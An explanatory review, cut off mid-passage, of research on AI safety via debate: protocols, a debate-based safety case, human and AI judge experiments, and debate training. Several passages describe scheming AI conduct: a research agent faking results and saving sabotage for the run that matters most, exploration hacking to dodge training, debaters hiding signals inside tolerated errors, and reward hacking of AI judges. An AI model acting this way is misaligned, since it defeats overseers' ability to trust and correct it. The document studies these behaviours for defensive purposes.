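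This form of debate provably works for any answer that people could confirm by checking every step of a written argument. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater needs computing time proportional to T log T, which is little more than it takes to go through the steps once, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. A person has to judge only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is.

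In exchange, Alice has to write out her whole argument. For a large change to a program, she would have to explain how and why every piece of the new code works. The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring a complete argument for every claim, so it is no use to the engineer.

People also disagree about individual steps. In one of the paper's examples, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because she thinks it is flawed. She has to state what fraction of people would agree, such as three quarters. If Bob disputes this, the judge puts the question to a sample of people, and Alice wins if the result is close to her figure. Small errors in such figures could add up over a long argument, so the proof requires that the probability of the final answer change by less than K × ε if no judgement's probability changes by more than ε. The number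 of human judgements needed then grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the argument.

That number can still be enormous. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, and even then it guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict improves the odds. Researchers seldom try to keep such constants small in a first proof, but a practical version would need smaller ones.

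### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier job when arguments are too long to write out. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She breaks that claim down in turn, and the debate continues until it reaches a claim that a person can judge. In each round, Alice gains if Bob's next estimates, or the person's verdict at the end, show that she was right about the direction of his error, and loses if they show the opposite.

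With the invoices, Bob can say that exactly one of the two halves is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Alice doesn't know which it is either. If she says that 50% is too low for the first half, she will be right only half the time, so on average she no longer gains anything from an error that nobody can find.

However, a dishonest Bob can exploit this rule. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 100 necessary steps. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He therefore gives each step a 99% probability of being correct, which is only one percentage point too low, but his claim implies that the conclusion is certainly false. Alice can gain very little from such small errors.

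The theorem therefore requires Alice's argument to be stable. This means that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. For the argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100. For a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, because the majority would be overturned only if a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those in favour, were wrong.

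Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two things about this protocol:

- An honest Alice can secure a positive payoff against any Bob, provided that she has a stable argument and can answer every question that comes up in it.
- For any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff low with only moderately more computing power than hers, even if her argument is unstable.

The protocol is therefore cautious. It turns away correct arguments that are unstable, since it can't distinguish them from false ones.

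The guarantee against a dishonest Alice has several limitations. It holds on average over many questions, so she may get away with a lie on some of them. Bob has to adapt to the Alice he faces, which makes training harder. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using the correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have. The computation Bob needs also grows by a factor of eight with every extra claim in a round, or about a billion for ten claims, so Alice can use only a few at a time, although stable arguments often rest on many pieces of evidence. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the co-authors found and fixed the error.

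In any one debate, the judge has the easy task of answering a single small question at the end. But the difference in reward between honesty and lying shrinks as the argument gets deeper. With d levels of argument, training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal.

### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work in bits, the ones and zeros a computer would use to store the question and the debate. A question's debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict.

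A judge can settle a debate between two AI systems about a long calculation by reading very little of it. One system, Alice, writes down the result of every elementary step, and the other, Bob, gives the position of one that he says is wrong. If there are s steps, the position takes log₂ s bits to write. The judge reads the position, the result of that step and its two inputs, which are one bit each, for a total of log₂ s + 3 bits. For a calculation with a million steps, that is 23 bits.

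The main theorem is that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus one fixed hint for each question length. So the judge needs to read very little to decide practically any question that debate can decide. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits under any protocol. The paper gives the example of a question a million bits long, for which the judge reads about 20 bits, close to the minimum. A calculation with n² steps would raise the figure only to 43.

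These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so obfuscated arguments can't arise. They also leave out human judgement, since the judge only checks elementary logic. A person deciding whether a study is flawed may need to read thirty pages to produce a one-bit answer. The theorem gives good reason to think the judge's reading time isn't what limits debate, but it doesn't make Bob any better at finding the error.

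### Objecting to fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced Bob's estimates with a simpler procedure for the same stable arguments. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. Bob may object that too few errors would overturn her conclusion, and if he is right, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, using weights calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate moves to that claim.

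Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support some statistical method, and says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. Bob has a better than one-in-four chance of finding one of these by checking a single paper from her list at random. If she says that 50 papers support the method, she would lose the majority if just one of them did not. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure, so he objects instead.

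Li and colleagues proved that Bob reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1 in ρᵈ, where ρ measures the same sensitivity as before. With a ρ of 4 and five levels of argument, the minimum probability is 1 in 1,024. At that rate, catching a lie with 99% certainty would take about 4,700 debates, each ending in one human judgement. By comparison, with 99 claims in every round, the full argument would have about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom.

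The guarantee holds for every question rather than only on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, so each debater does best by following the rules honestly, whatever the other does. Bob no longer has to adapt to a particular Alice, which should make training more stable.

The paper also proves that nobody can do much better. If debaters and judges can only put questions to human judgement and can't examine how it works, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ questions. In the invoice example, Alice's figure is right only if both halves are right, so ρ is 2. Ten rounds then give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 questions, so if Bob doesn't know where the error is, he might as well check every invoice.

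This refines the conclusion Barnes and Christiano reached in 2020. Debate can deal with obfuscation when the argument is robust, but a fragile argument takes nearly as much work as checking everything. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of fragile arguments, since one false step ruins them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit computer-checkable proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate the rest.

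### Winning with well-chosen truths

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many different sets of true statements may lead to the same correct verdict, so even a debater that always wins honestly can choose among them for its own reasons. Suppose a model that favours sellers is defending a seller who is in the right. It could win by citing only the wording of the listing, but it could also add true stories about buyers who lied, which could leave the judge more suspicious of the next buyer.

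Holland and colleagues worked out how Alice can send hidden signals in the 2023 protocol, in which she states probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. With K = 1, the tolerance is about 0.17 percentage points. If the true figure is 75%, Alice can say 75.1% or 74.9% to send different signals, and the judge will accept either. Each signal carries little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, they have the cross-examiner look for errors that lean the same way over several rounds. This limits how much Alice can signal but doesn't stop her, and it gives the judge more work.

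### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. They worry that such an agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The company would have to defend four claims:

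1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Its error rate stays low once it is at work.
4. The company can tolerate errors at that rate.

The theorems about debate mainly support claim 2. For claim 1, the company also has to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting this, such as training Bob further while Alice stays fixed, to see whether her reward drops, but they say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee. Ordinary training also might not find the best way to play in a reasonable time. The later October 2026 protocol may help with that, because dominant strategies should be easier to learn.

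Claim 2 also needs more than a good protocol. A debate is a faster way to reach the result of an imaginary exhaustive debate, in which people judge every possible line of argument. The exhaustive debate would therefore have to arrive at the truth, and it might not. A researcher's sense of which project is promising may be impossible to put into arguments. A debater could use a word in different senses in different branches of an argument, which cross-examination would expose but prover-estimator debate might miss. People may also share a bias. Judges' random mistakes average out over many debates, but the model learns to exploit shared ones.

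For claim 3, the company keeps debating the agent's actions while the agent works and training it on the verdicts. This is acceptable only if a few mistakes can't do serious harm before the training corrects them. Claim 4 addresses that condition. In the sketch, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps twelve hours at a time, sends back a research paper, and loses all memory of the run. A separate checking model then debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

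Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, one in 1,000 is bad, and sabotaging a paper takes at least 20 bad actions. The average run then has only one bad action, too few for sabotage. But the same error rate allows 100 bad actions over 100 runs, so a scheming agent could behave perfectly in 99 runs and take all 100 bad actions in the run that matters most. The argument therefore works only if the agent can't coordinate across runs. Wiping its memory helps, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating.

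They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure. The proofs can't help with this because they treat people's answers to the small questions at the end of a debate as correct. Only experiments can show how well people answer those questions after listening to two skilled debaters.

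## Whether debate helps human judges reach the truth

To measure how well people judge debates, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. The debaters must also know something the judge doesn't, or the judge could answer without them. Some researchers hide a text from the judge that the debaters can read. Others give the judge too little time to read the text, or choose a subject that few people know well. Nearly all offer one right answer and one wrong one, so a judge who guesses would be right half the time.

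The result also depends on what researchers compare debate with. They can use a judge's unaided answer, or the answer the same judge gave before the debate. More often they use consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer unopposed. They usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

Suppose an AI system would get 90% of some questions right, and judges who watch it debate a copy of itself get 80% right. A judge who always accepts a consultant's answer will be right 50% of the time if researchers assign that answer, so debate looks very useful. In open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway, the same judge is right 90% of the time, and debate looks harmful. The first comparison suits a system that may be trying to deceive people, while the second is closer to how people use AI today.

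### Debates about short stories

The early studies used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters and to pick supporting quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with the whole story to choose between two answers. With only the story, they were right 63–70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Accuracy rose to 72–74% when they also saw the quotations, but was only 68–72% when they saw the arguments as well. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

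The two writers had not replied to each other, and much of a debate's value may come from such replies. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), therefore added a counter-argument on each side and gave carefully selected judges five minutes to answer. The judges were right 72% of the time with the full exchange and 75% with only the story and the quotations, a difference that could be due to chance.

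These judges had little time, but they had the story and could look for the answer in it themselves. The time they spent on the arguments left them less time to do so.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) withheld the story from the judge. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could read the story and quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04), although the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

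The judges' mistakes help to explain the difference. In about half of the mistakes after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate the opponent can simply quote it. Mistakes after debates often had more ordinary causes. In 46% of them the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in 25% the judge had decided after one round, before either side could reply. (There were only about 25 mistakes of each kind to study.)

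When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage disappeared, with judges right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 was less effective at deceiving judges, who still chose the right answer 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one as a consultant, compared with 60% when a human did. Debate therefore helped more against the more skilful deceivers, which is encouraging if future AI systems become better at deception. The comparison between debate and consultancy is imperfect because Michael and colleagues added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, and the group of debaters changed during the study.

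The judges also had to say how sure they were. Their score was

S = log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Saying 50% at the start and stopping there scores −1. A judge who is right 84% of the time and always says 84% would average −0.63 before the charge for extra rounds. One who is right just as often but always says 99% would average −1.08, because a confident mistake costs so much. The real averages were −0.89 after human debates and −1.24 after human consultancies. People who consulted a single adviser would therefore have scored better by admitting at the start that they had no idea. The debate judges did beat that score, though not by much for people who were right five times in six.

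Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results by having language models debate questions about stories the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right up to 88% of the time, far more often than without help. The researchers also made the models more persuasive, for instance by having a model write several arguments and use the most convincing one. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. But when judges heard from a single consultant instead, they became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive, because the added persuasiveness mostly helped consultants defending wrong answers. Those defending right answers already argued well and had less room to improve.

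This is the best early evidence for using debate in training, since training a debater to win makes it more persuasive. But a question about a story the judge can't see is a favourable test, because a single genuine quotation can do much to settle it, and the debaters need access to the text but no skill that the judge lacks.

### When the AI is usually right

People who check an AI's answer normally know what the answer is and expect it to be correct. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) recreated that situation. In its first study, 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a language model, which they knew was usually but not always right. Its initial answer was right for three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments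 for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all its answers. Reading both arguments made no reliable difference overall (73% with them, 69% without), but it did help when the model was wrong, which is when checking matters most. That result came from an unplanned analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

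The second study allowed far more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an AI's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same AI. The list didn't help, and the two halves scored 73% and 74%. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

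Doing research made the freelancers more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including those who were offered $15 for every question they got right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. For example, if a long answer contains nine true statements and one mistake that invalidates it, someone who expects the answer to be right might confirm several of the true statements and feel reassured without finding the mistake.

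A debate can hide which side the AI would have taken, but a judge may guess. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any such method than with open consultancy by a modern model. The experiments on people's existing beliefs described next do not make this comparison, because their consultants also argued for assigned answers.

### Judges who already have an opinion

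People are more likely to have strong feelings about COVID-19 than about a science fiction story they haven't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about it were true. One true claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks, which a firm believer in masks may be tempted to reject. GPT-4o argued both sides in debates and one side in consultancies, citing research papers, and participants could ask it questions. The table shows how often participants were right before and after, across 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

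| Judges' earlier views | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Debate added seven points in both groups. Its lead over consultancy was 15 points among mainstream judges but only five among sceptics, where it could be chance. The gap comes from how consultancy affected mainstream judges, so it doesn't show that debate works better on them. When Rahman and colleagues tested whether the two groups differed in this respect, the result was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

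Consultants did harm by talking judges out of correct answers. About half of the judges who started with the right answer switched when a consultant argued for the wrong one. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates.

Debate also made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a judge who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than always saying 50%, and 0.231 after debate, which is slightly better.

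### Subjects that few people know

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covers ten scientific subjects that people often get wrong, such as whether anyone has captured an image of a black hole. The researchers wrote ten pairs of statements for each subject. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research into such flights and then gave up on them as unviable.

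Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Each of the 507 participants took part in a single debate or consultancy and chose a statement before and after it. Roughly half began with the right general belief, in this case that supersonic aircraft exist.

Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028). Of the 92 judges, 19 changed from a wrong answer to a right one, and four changed from right to wrong. Among 80 other judges, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate raised average confidence less, from 58 to 68.

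This is good evidence that debate corrects more mistakes than it causes, but 57.6% accuracy (53 of 92) is modest for a choice between two statements. Random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Among those who began with the wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong.

Two other groups in the same study read debates and answered before they began a discussion, so their answers can be used to check the main result.

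| What people did | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Neither of the last two gains is statistically significant by itself. Across all 324 debate readers, the rise was from 48% to 59%. Ten points is probably a better estimate of the gain than the headline figure of 16, partly because the main group happened to start so low.

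Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions. After a debate about the ban on supersonic flights, for example, they asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. On these new questions, 58.4% of 89 people were right, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit appears to transfer, since 58.4% is almost the same as the main group's 57.6%. But the result isn't significantly better than chance, and the margin of error on the comparison with the main group is about 14 points either way, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit transfers.

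Carro and colleagues had made the truth fairly easy to defend, so it is surprising that the gains weren't larger. Each debater had to stay consistent with the general belief behind its statement. In the debate about supersonic flights, one side pointed out that Concorde had started carrying passengers in 1976, and the other had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner. Readers probably had difficulty because they couldn't verify either claim. They were told not to look anything up, and, unlike in the debates about stories, no software marked quotations as genuine.

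### Asking more than one judge

A jury might do better than a single judge. If three judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When three judges independently choose between two answers after a debate, their majority vote is right 65% of the time if each judge has a 60% chance of being right, but only 35% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Voting therefore helps only if the debate leaves each judge more than 50% likely to be right.

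Carro and colleagues made up 72 groups of three from people who had separately read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the judge's stated confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest of any method they tried with people. Both gains after the debate are statistically significant. But these people never worked as a group, and weighted voting beat simple majority voting after the debate by only two groups out of 72.

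Confident judges were right more often, which supports weighting votes by confidence. Across the main debate group and the people who later talked to each other, those whose confidence was at least 75 were right 74% of the time. A company could act only on confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking, although many debates would then produce no usable verdict.

Discussing the debate with each other didn't make judges more accurate. Small groups talked in an online chat for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0% before the chat and 62.2% after it. After discussion with two AI models, each arguing for one statement, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

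Choosing judges carefully might improve accuracy more than adding judges. In Michael and colleagues' debates about stories, every judge in the better half of the group was right at least 90% of the time. Some of those judges were no doubt lucky, but researchers could test candidates' skill at judging before choosing them.

### AI models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges. The table shows how often six of the models were right when the researchers gave them no instructions about what to believe.

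| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the improvement in GPT-5.2 and the collapse in Gemma, a small open model, are statistically significant. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84% to 77%. The paper's title contrasts humans, who correct their judgements, with AI models, which do not. That fairly describes the changes, but most of these models were far more accurate than the people, both before and after. They probably knew many of the facts from their training data, and a debate adds little for a judge who already knows the answer.

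To create AI judges that needed correcting, Carro and colleagues told models to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy hardly changed overall, and it fell from 13% to 8% when the model was assigned a false belief. The researchers had asked each model to answer authentically from its assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it good enough reason. They acknowledge that the results may partly measure how each model reconciled those two requests.

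When a panel of seven AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 51% to 48%. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% when the seven were a mixture of models with different invented backgrounds. Because the mixed panels varied in both model and background, the experiment doesn't show which of these helped. Copies tended to follow the majority, whether or not it was right. Forcing three copies to reach a unanimous verdict lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

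In a study by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o judged more accurately than the human participants when it was given their age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. With these profiles, it was right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew whom they were addressing, and 77.3% when they didn't. The human participants were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a profile was right 69.8% of the time.

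The borrowed identities made GPT-4o more accurate, but didn't bring its judgments closer to those of the people it was imitating. After a debate, it agreed with the human judges 68% of the time without an identity and 66% with one. GPT-4o was also the debater in all these sessions, and its training data probably covered the pandemic extensively. Its higher accuracy on these claims doesn't establish that it could judge a debate about a topic absent from its training data.

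### Verdicts that follow the style

A debater can win through better evidence or more attractive presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, separated these effects using four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had to keep to the facts of the story, which the judge couldn't read. The researchers then rewrote the speeches of one debater, sometimes the culprit's accuser and sometimes the other, in one of four styles chosen to exploit known weaknesses in human judgement, such as a liking for longer answers or technical language.

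Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a small bonus for naming the culprit. Even with an opponent there to object, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them (p = 0.002, plausible range 3 to 14 points). In an otherwise even debate, the side using the style would win about 59% of the time, and giving the style to its opponent instead would lower its chance of winning by about 17 points.

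The four styles had similar estimated effects, between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The study therefore shows that the styles work as a group, but not which individual styles work.

Liu and colleagues also had six AI models judge each rewritten debate before showing it to people. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the restyled side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of wording that had already swayed at least one AI model, and ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. A debater trained against an AI judge might have a larger one, because its training repeats a similar selection thousands of times.

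Only one side used a style in each debate. In training, both debaters are usually copies of one model and would pick up the same habits, so the effects on the verdict might cancel out. But the debaters would still learn to spend effort on something unrelated to the truth.

People who noticed the style were less affected by it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the side using it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. They made up only 30% of those who saw a restyled debate, and they may already have been more careful readers, so this doesn't prove that a warning would protect everyone. Participants who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who mentioned other things, such as motive or opportunity. Another possible remedy, which would be easy to test, is a checklist on which the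 judge lists the physical evidence for each accusation.

Speaking order appeared to matter even more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story kept the same order in all its versions, so this compares two stories with two others, and the first two may just have been easier. Overall, judges were right only about half the time.

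### The studies side by side

No two of these studies set the same task, so the figures in the table are not directly comparable.

| Study | Judges | What the judge lacked | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one argument each | 194 online workers | Time to read the story | Story and quotations only | 68–72% against 72–74% |
| Parrish and colleagues, with replies | 16 selected freelancers | Time to read the story | Story and quotations only | 72% against 75%, could be chance |
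| Michael and colleagues | 19 people, who also debated | The story | Consultancy | 84% against 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | People who hadn't read the story | The story | No help | Up to 88%, better than no help |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 192 people | Specialist knowledge | The same AI without two-sided arguments | 73% against 69%, could be chance |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people with known views | Knowledge of the research | Consultancy | 70% against 60% |
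| Carro and colleagues | 92 people in the main debate group | Specialist knowledge | Their own earlier answer | 58% against 41% |
| Liu and colleagues | 369 people | The story | The same debate without the style | 8.6 points towards the side with the style |

The highest scores come from debates about hidden stories, where an honest debater could often win by finding the right passage and quoting it. Judges did much worse on the detective stories, where the debaters also had to keep to the facts but the judge had to work out what those facts implied. This suggests that debate is better at bringing out evidence than at helping people reason from it. If so, it would be more useful for finding a line of faulty code than for deciding whether a research plan is sound. A proper test would need to give the same judges and debaters both kinds of question.

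## Whether debate helps AI judges and improves training

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but training needs far more verdicts than people can give. If a model practises on 500 debates at each of 1,000 training steps, and a person takes ten minutes to judge each debate, the judging would take more than 83,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. Developers therefore use another AI model as the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), add that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of words or word fragments, too many for anyone to read in time. They expect developers to have each generation of models judge the next, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

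A developer can turn verdicts into a reward by asking the judge several times whether an answer is correct and using the share of yes votes. Six yes votes out of eight give a reward of 0.75. Training compares each answer's reward with those of the model's other attempts at the same question, so a judge that is equally harsh on all of them does little harm, but if a trick fools the judge, the model learns to use it.

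Debate might make a weaker model's verdicts more accurate at first without preventing reward hacking over a long training run. Most experiments so far have tested only accuracy.

### First attempts in 2024

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, including reading, science, mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all nine when the consultant argued for an assigned answer, a comparison that favours debate. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. On the other questions it helped a little or not at all.

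In the same study, when the consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges believed it just as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so training on their verdicts would have reinforced its mistakes. With an opponent present, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong answer, though slightly worse at accepting a right one.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate. They had it debate copies of itself about stories the judge couldn't read, and reinforced the speeches that won more of the judge's confidence. Nobody told the model which answers were right, but judges were four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the same model before this training. Training a consultant to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

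The debaters learned to quote nearly twice as many words from the story. The consultants, who had no opponent to expose a lack of evidence, seemed to quote less and repeated themselves more. The consultants' tactics also worked less consistently on a different judge, which suggests they had learned the quirks of the one they trained with.

Debate helped judges mostly by letting them hear both sides, and rebuttal added little. Judges were right 68% of the time with one consultant and 77% with a debate. They were right 75% of the time when they read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's case.

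### When a critic helps the judge

A judge who can't see the story obviously benefits from quotations. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed this advantage by letting the judge see everything. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle. Another copy of the same model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. Both argued for their positions, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution without a critic.

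Plain accuracy would be a misleading score here. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 75% of the time and is useless. Elasky and colleagues instead used a score called macro-F1, which starts with

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. They calculated the same score for spotting wrong solutions and averaged the two. The judge that accepts everything gets 0.86 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, an average of 0.43.

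The table shows how many points debate added to this score, multiplied by 100. The last column shows how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict, first without a critic and then with one.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
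| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two differences could be due to chance. The first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, so the three successful pairs gained between 7 and 16 points.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held in all three successful pairs and failed in the other two:

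- The critic was better than the judge, working alone, at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.
- The judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. If the critic named an input that would break a program, for example, the judge worked through what the program would do with it.

In the unsuccessful pairs, the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were a witness statement. The small model whose accuracy collapsed after it read debates in the study by Carro and colleagues may have had a similar problem. There were only five pairs, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so nobody can tell whether either condition alone would be enough. The debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairs, including the unsuccessful ones, so that advantage alone doesn't make a critic useful.

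In the successful pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

When Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the critic's opening statement, judges in the successful pairs reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. For labelling answers, one critique is therefore enough, and it takes less compute than a longer debate.

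However, this critic was free to agree with the proposer and received no reward for winning. The judges who benefited scored within three points of the critic, so they had largely adopted its view. That is fine while the critic is trying to be right, but debate training rewards the critic for changing the judge's mind.

### Training a solver against a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind paper behind the post of the same name, tested what happens then. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult competition mathematics:

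1. Alice receives a problem, reasons in private, and writes out a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob, who is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
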